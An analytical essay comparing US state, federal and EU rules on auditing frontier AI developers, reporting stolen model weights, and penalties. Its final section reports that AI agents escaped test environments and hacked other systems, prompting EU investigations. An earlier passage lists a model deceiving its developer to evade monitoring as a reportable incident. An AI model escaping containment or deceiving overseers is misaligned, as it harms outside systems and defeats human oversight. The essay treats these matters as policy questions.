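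Under both the Illinois act and the federal bill, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. An auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act does more to counter this for very large developers, whose assessors need a federal licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified failed to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation, unless the assessor had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored.

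Finding qualified auditors will be difficult. Latham & Watkins expect that many traditional auditors will lack expertise in AI safety, while many AI researchers will lack audit experience or sufficient independence from developers. Auditing weight security also requires people who understand data centres and espionage.

Auditors can create security risks too, because they learn where the defences are weak. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act let developers ban copying and note-taking and require auditors to work on site. These precautions are reasonable, but a developer could use them to slow an audit down. For very large developers, the federal bill requires the assessor to report any material limit on access, so that readers can tell a clean result from an incomplete investigation.

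In the engineer's case, an Illinois auditor would check whether the developer had kept the promises in its framework. If the developer had promised to investigate every serious alert within a day, the auditor could find the one it neglected and perhaps uncover the theft. But the auditor mainly assesses whether the developer "substantially complied", so one missed alert among hundreds might appear only as a deviation in an otherwise favourable report.

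### California's first year

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), sets out how California should implement SB 53. The report describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. It says California still needs to strengthen its system of outside evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

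SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification for the security of model weights. Apart from what companies publish, the state receives reports of critical safety incidents, complaints from employees, and, normally every three months, summaries of companies' assessments of risks from internal use. None of these is a regular test of whether a developer's defences work.

There are also no official figures for the first year yet. From 1 January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about incidents. A first report that lists no thefts of weights would not show that none happened, because the law makes very few thefts reportable.

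Employees may therefore be the state's best source of information. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the law or a serious danger to the public. A security engineer who reported colleagues for ignoring a promised alert procedure would probably be protected. To decide which staff are protected, the law uses a broader definition of an incident that includes weight thefts causing property damage or loss. New York's final act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

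### What counts as a reportable incident

California, Illinois and New York all require developers to report unauthorised access to model weights, tampering with them and exfiltration, but only where the event "results in death or bodily injury". California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident. Illinois and New York allow 72 hours from when the developer has reason to believe one has occurred.

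New York's original version was broader. According to Alston & Bird, unauthorised disclosure of weights was among the events that developers had to report because they increased the risk of critical harm, even if the harm had not yet happened. The final act uses California's narrower definition (New York State Senate, 2026).

Requiring reports only for incidents that cause harm filters out trivial events, but it works poorly for stolen weights. The thief may not use the model for months, and investigators may never connect an attack to it. A report made after someone has been injured is also too late for the most useful responses, such as warning other developers about the same method or looking for other employees the thief has approached.

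All three laws also have a 24-hour rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. If a developer learned that terrorists had stolen its weights and planned to use them the next day, the theft would still not qualify, because it had not yet injured anyone.

The FRONTIER Act removes the condition and makes any unauthorised access to weights reportable within 72 hours. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, three of its four kinds of incident don't require harm: unauthorised access to weights, loss of control of a model, and a model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring.

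This definition could produce many minor reports. For example, an employee who opens a weights file an hour after their permission expires has accessed it without authorisation, even if the weights never leave the building. The Under Secretary could reduce the burden by accepting very short reports for such cases. The definition also leaves out some serious events. The contractors' use of Mythos in April 2026 would probably not count, because they never had access to its weights.

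Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) would go further for companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon. Their contracts would require them to report theft of weights, credible evidence of attempted theft, and material vulnerabilities that could lead to theft. The duty would cover any model the contractor develops, including those the Pentagon does not use. It would also cover a foreign adversary's attempts to obtain sensitive AI information through compromised staff, so a contractor would have to report a failed bribe if it knew a foreign government was behind it.

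The bill's reporting deadlines conflict. Contractors have 72 hours to report thefts, attempted thefts and related vulnerabilities, but a separate item gives them seven days to report vulnerabilities that could let someone extract a model. A flaw that exposes the weights falls under both deadlines. The bill would also need a clear threshold for reporting attempts, because a leading developer may receive suspicious emails every day. It leaves that threshold to guidance that the Pentagon would have to issue within 90 days.

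### A quiet copy under each law

Suppose the developer discovers on 1 June that the bribed engineer has copied its weights. The copy is outside the company, but there is no sign that anyone has used it. The developer sells its models in all three states and the EU, has signed the EU's Code, and supplies the Pentagon. If all the state laws and both federal bills were in force, its duties would be:

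| Law | Must the developer report the copy? | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | – | – |
| RAISE Act | No | – | – |
| Illinois act | No | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | 4 June | The Under Secretary, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| S. 4656 | Yes | 4 June | The Pentagon, which passes it to the NSA and Cyber Command, among others |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | 6 June | The AI Office |

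In the EU, the duty to report stolen weights depends on the Code. The AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. Its definition covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, but does not mention theft of weights. The Code treats exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report within five days. A developer that has not signed could argue that a stolen copy nobody has used has not yet caused serious harm.

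After the first report, the Code calls for updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It is hard to say when a theft of weights is resolved, because nobody can take back the stolen copy.

If someone used the stolen model in a December attack that injured people, the developer would have to report the theft in all three states once it learned that its model was involved. Officials would then hear about the theft at least six months after the developer did, unless the developer had already told them voluntarily or because another law required it.

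All these deadlines depend in some way on what the developer knows. In this case, the unread alert in the second month might already have given the company reason to suspect a theft. If a deadline starts only when staff notice a theft, a company with poor monitoring will have fewer incidents to report. Legislators could instead start it when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed, although regulators would then have to decide what monitoring is reasonable. A separate duty to investigate serious alerts would be easier to enforce.

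### Penalties and the value of a model

The maximum penalties differ enormously:

| Law | Maximum penalty | Who can seek or impose it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General |
| RAISE Act and Illinois act | $1 million for the first violation, then $3 million each | State Attorney General |
| FRONTIER Act | $1 million per violation for each day it continues | US Attorney General, and state attorneys general who opt in |
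| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day, with criminal penalties if wilful | Federal authorities |
| S. 4656 | None in its reporting section | The Pentagon could use ordinary contract remedies |
| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which is about 1.3 per cent of RAND's figure for the computing cost of training GPT-4 and 0.5 per cent of its figure for Gemini Ultra, both old models. The state laws impose their framework duty only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so $1 million is less than one day's revenue for any company subject to it.

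A penalty smaller than the value of the model can still affect a developer's decisions if it exceeds what the developer saves by leaving out a control, after allowing for the chance that nobody notices. Suppose a developer has promised a hardware cap on outgoing data that costs $50 million a year. California would have to prove at least 50 separate violations to make breaking the promise as expensive as keeping it, and New York or Illinois would have to prove 18. Under the FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting 50 days would be enough.

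The EU's maximum fine is more effective against a large company. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, it is €600 million. With only a 10 per cent chance that the Commission would find the weakness and impose the full fine, the expected cost would be €60 million, more than a control that cost €50 million. Actual fines may be well below the maximum, which would weaken this incentive.

Another gap in the state laws is that every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the penalty sections apply only to large ones. A frontier developer with a dangerous model and revenue of $400 million must report an incident but faces no civil penalty under these sections if it doesn't. The FRONTIER Act's penalties cover every frontier developer.

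That bill would also let courts order a developer to comply. An order to install a promised control is more useful than a fine before anyone has stolen the weights. But a court could enforce only what the framework promises or the law requires, so an order would not fix a weak framework by itself.

High penalties can discourage reporting if a report gives the regulator evidence against the company. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential safety programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. An AI law could similarly reduce the penalty for a developer that reports a theft quickly, while keeping the full penalty for one that hides it. Such leniency would be especially useful for encouraging reports of failed attacks, which outsiders would otherwise be unlikely to hear about.

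### Enforcement in the EU

The Commission gained its main enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The AI Act also lets it demand documents, appoint independent experts for an evaluation, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer that refuses to provide information or access.

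These powers are better suited to examining a model than to inspecting the building that houses it. The Act provides for access to a model through its interfaces or other technical means, including source code, but the articles on these evaluations do not mention visits to data centres. The security duty also covers a model's physical infrastructure, but the Commission may have to rely on documents and the company's cooperation to check who has physical access to the servers.

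The first formal cases may concern escaped AI agents rather than stolen weights. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web wrote in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* that by mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

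The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this puts such incidents beyond the Commission's reach. The exemption gives a developer little help if the model was already on sale, and it excludes "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test stops being internal when an agent attacks another company's servers. The developer could reply that it designed a closed test and that an accidental escape does not make the test a real-world one.

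The developers have the stronger argument about what kind of test they planned, but the Commission can also ask whether they secured the model properly. Recital 115 extends cybersecurity protection across a model's entire lifecycle, and isolation and monitoring are security measures as well as parts of a test. If the Commission wins on this point, it could act against a poorly isolated research cluster before anyone copies a model out of it. A loss would strengthen developers' case that the security duty doesn't cover unreleased weights.
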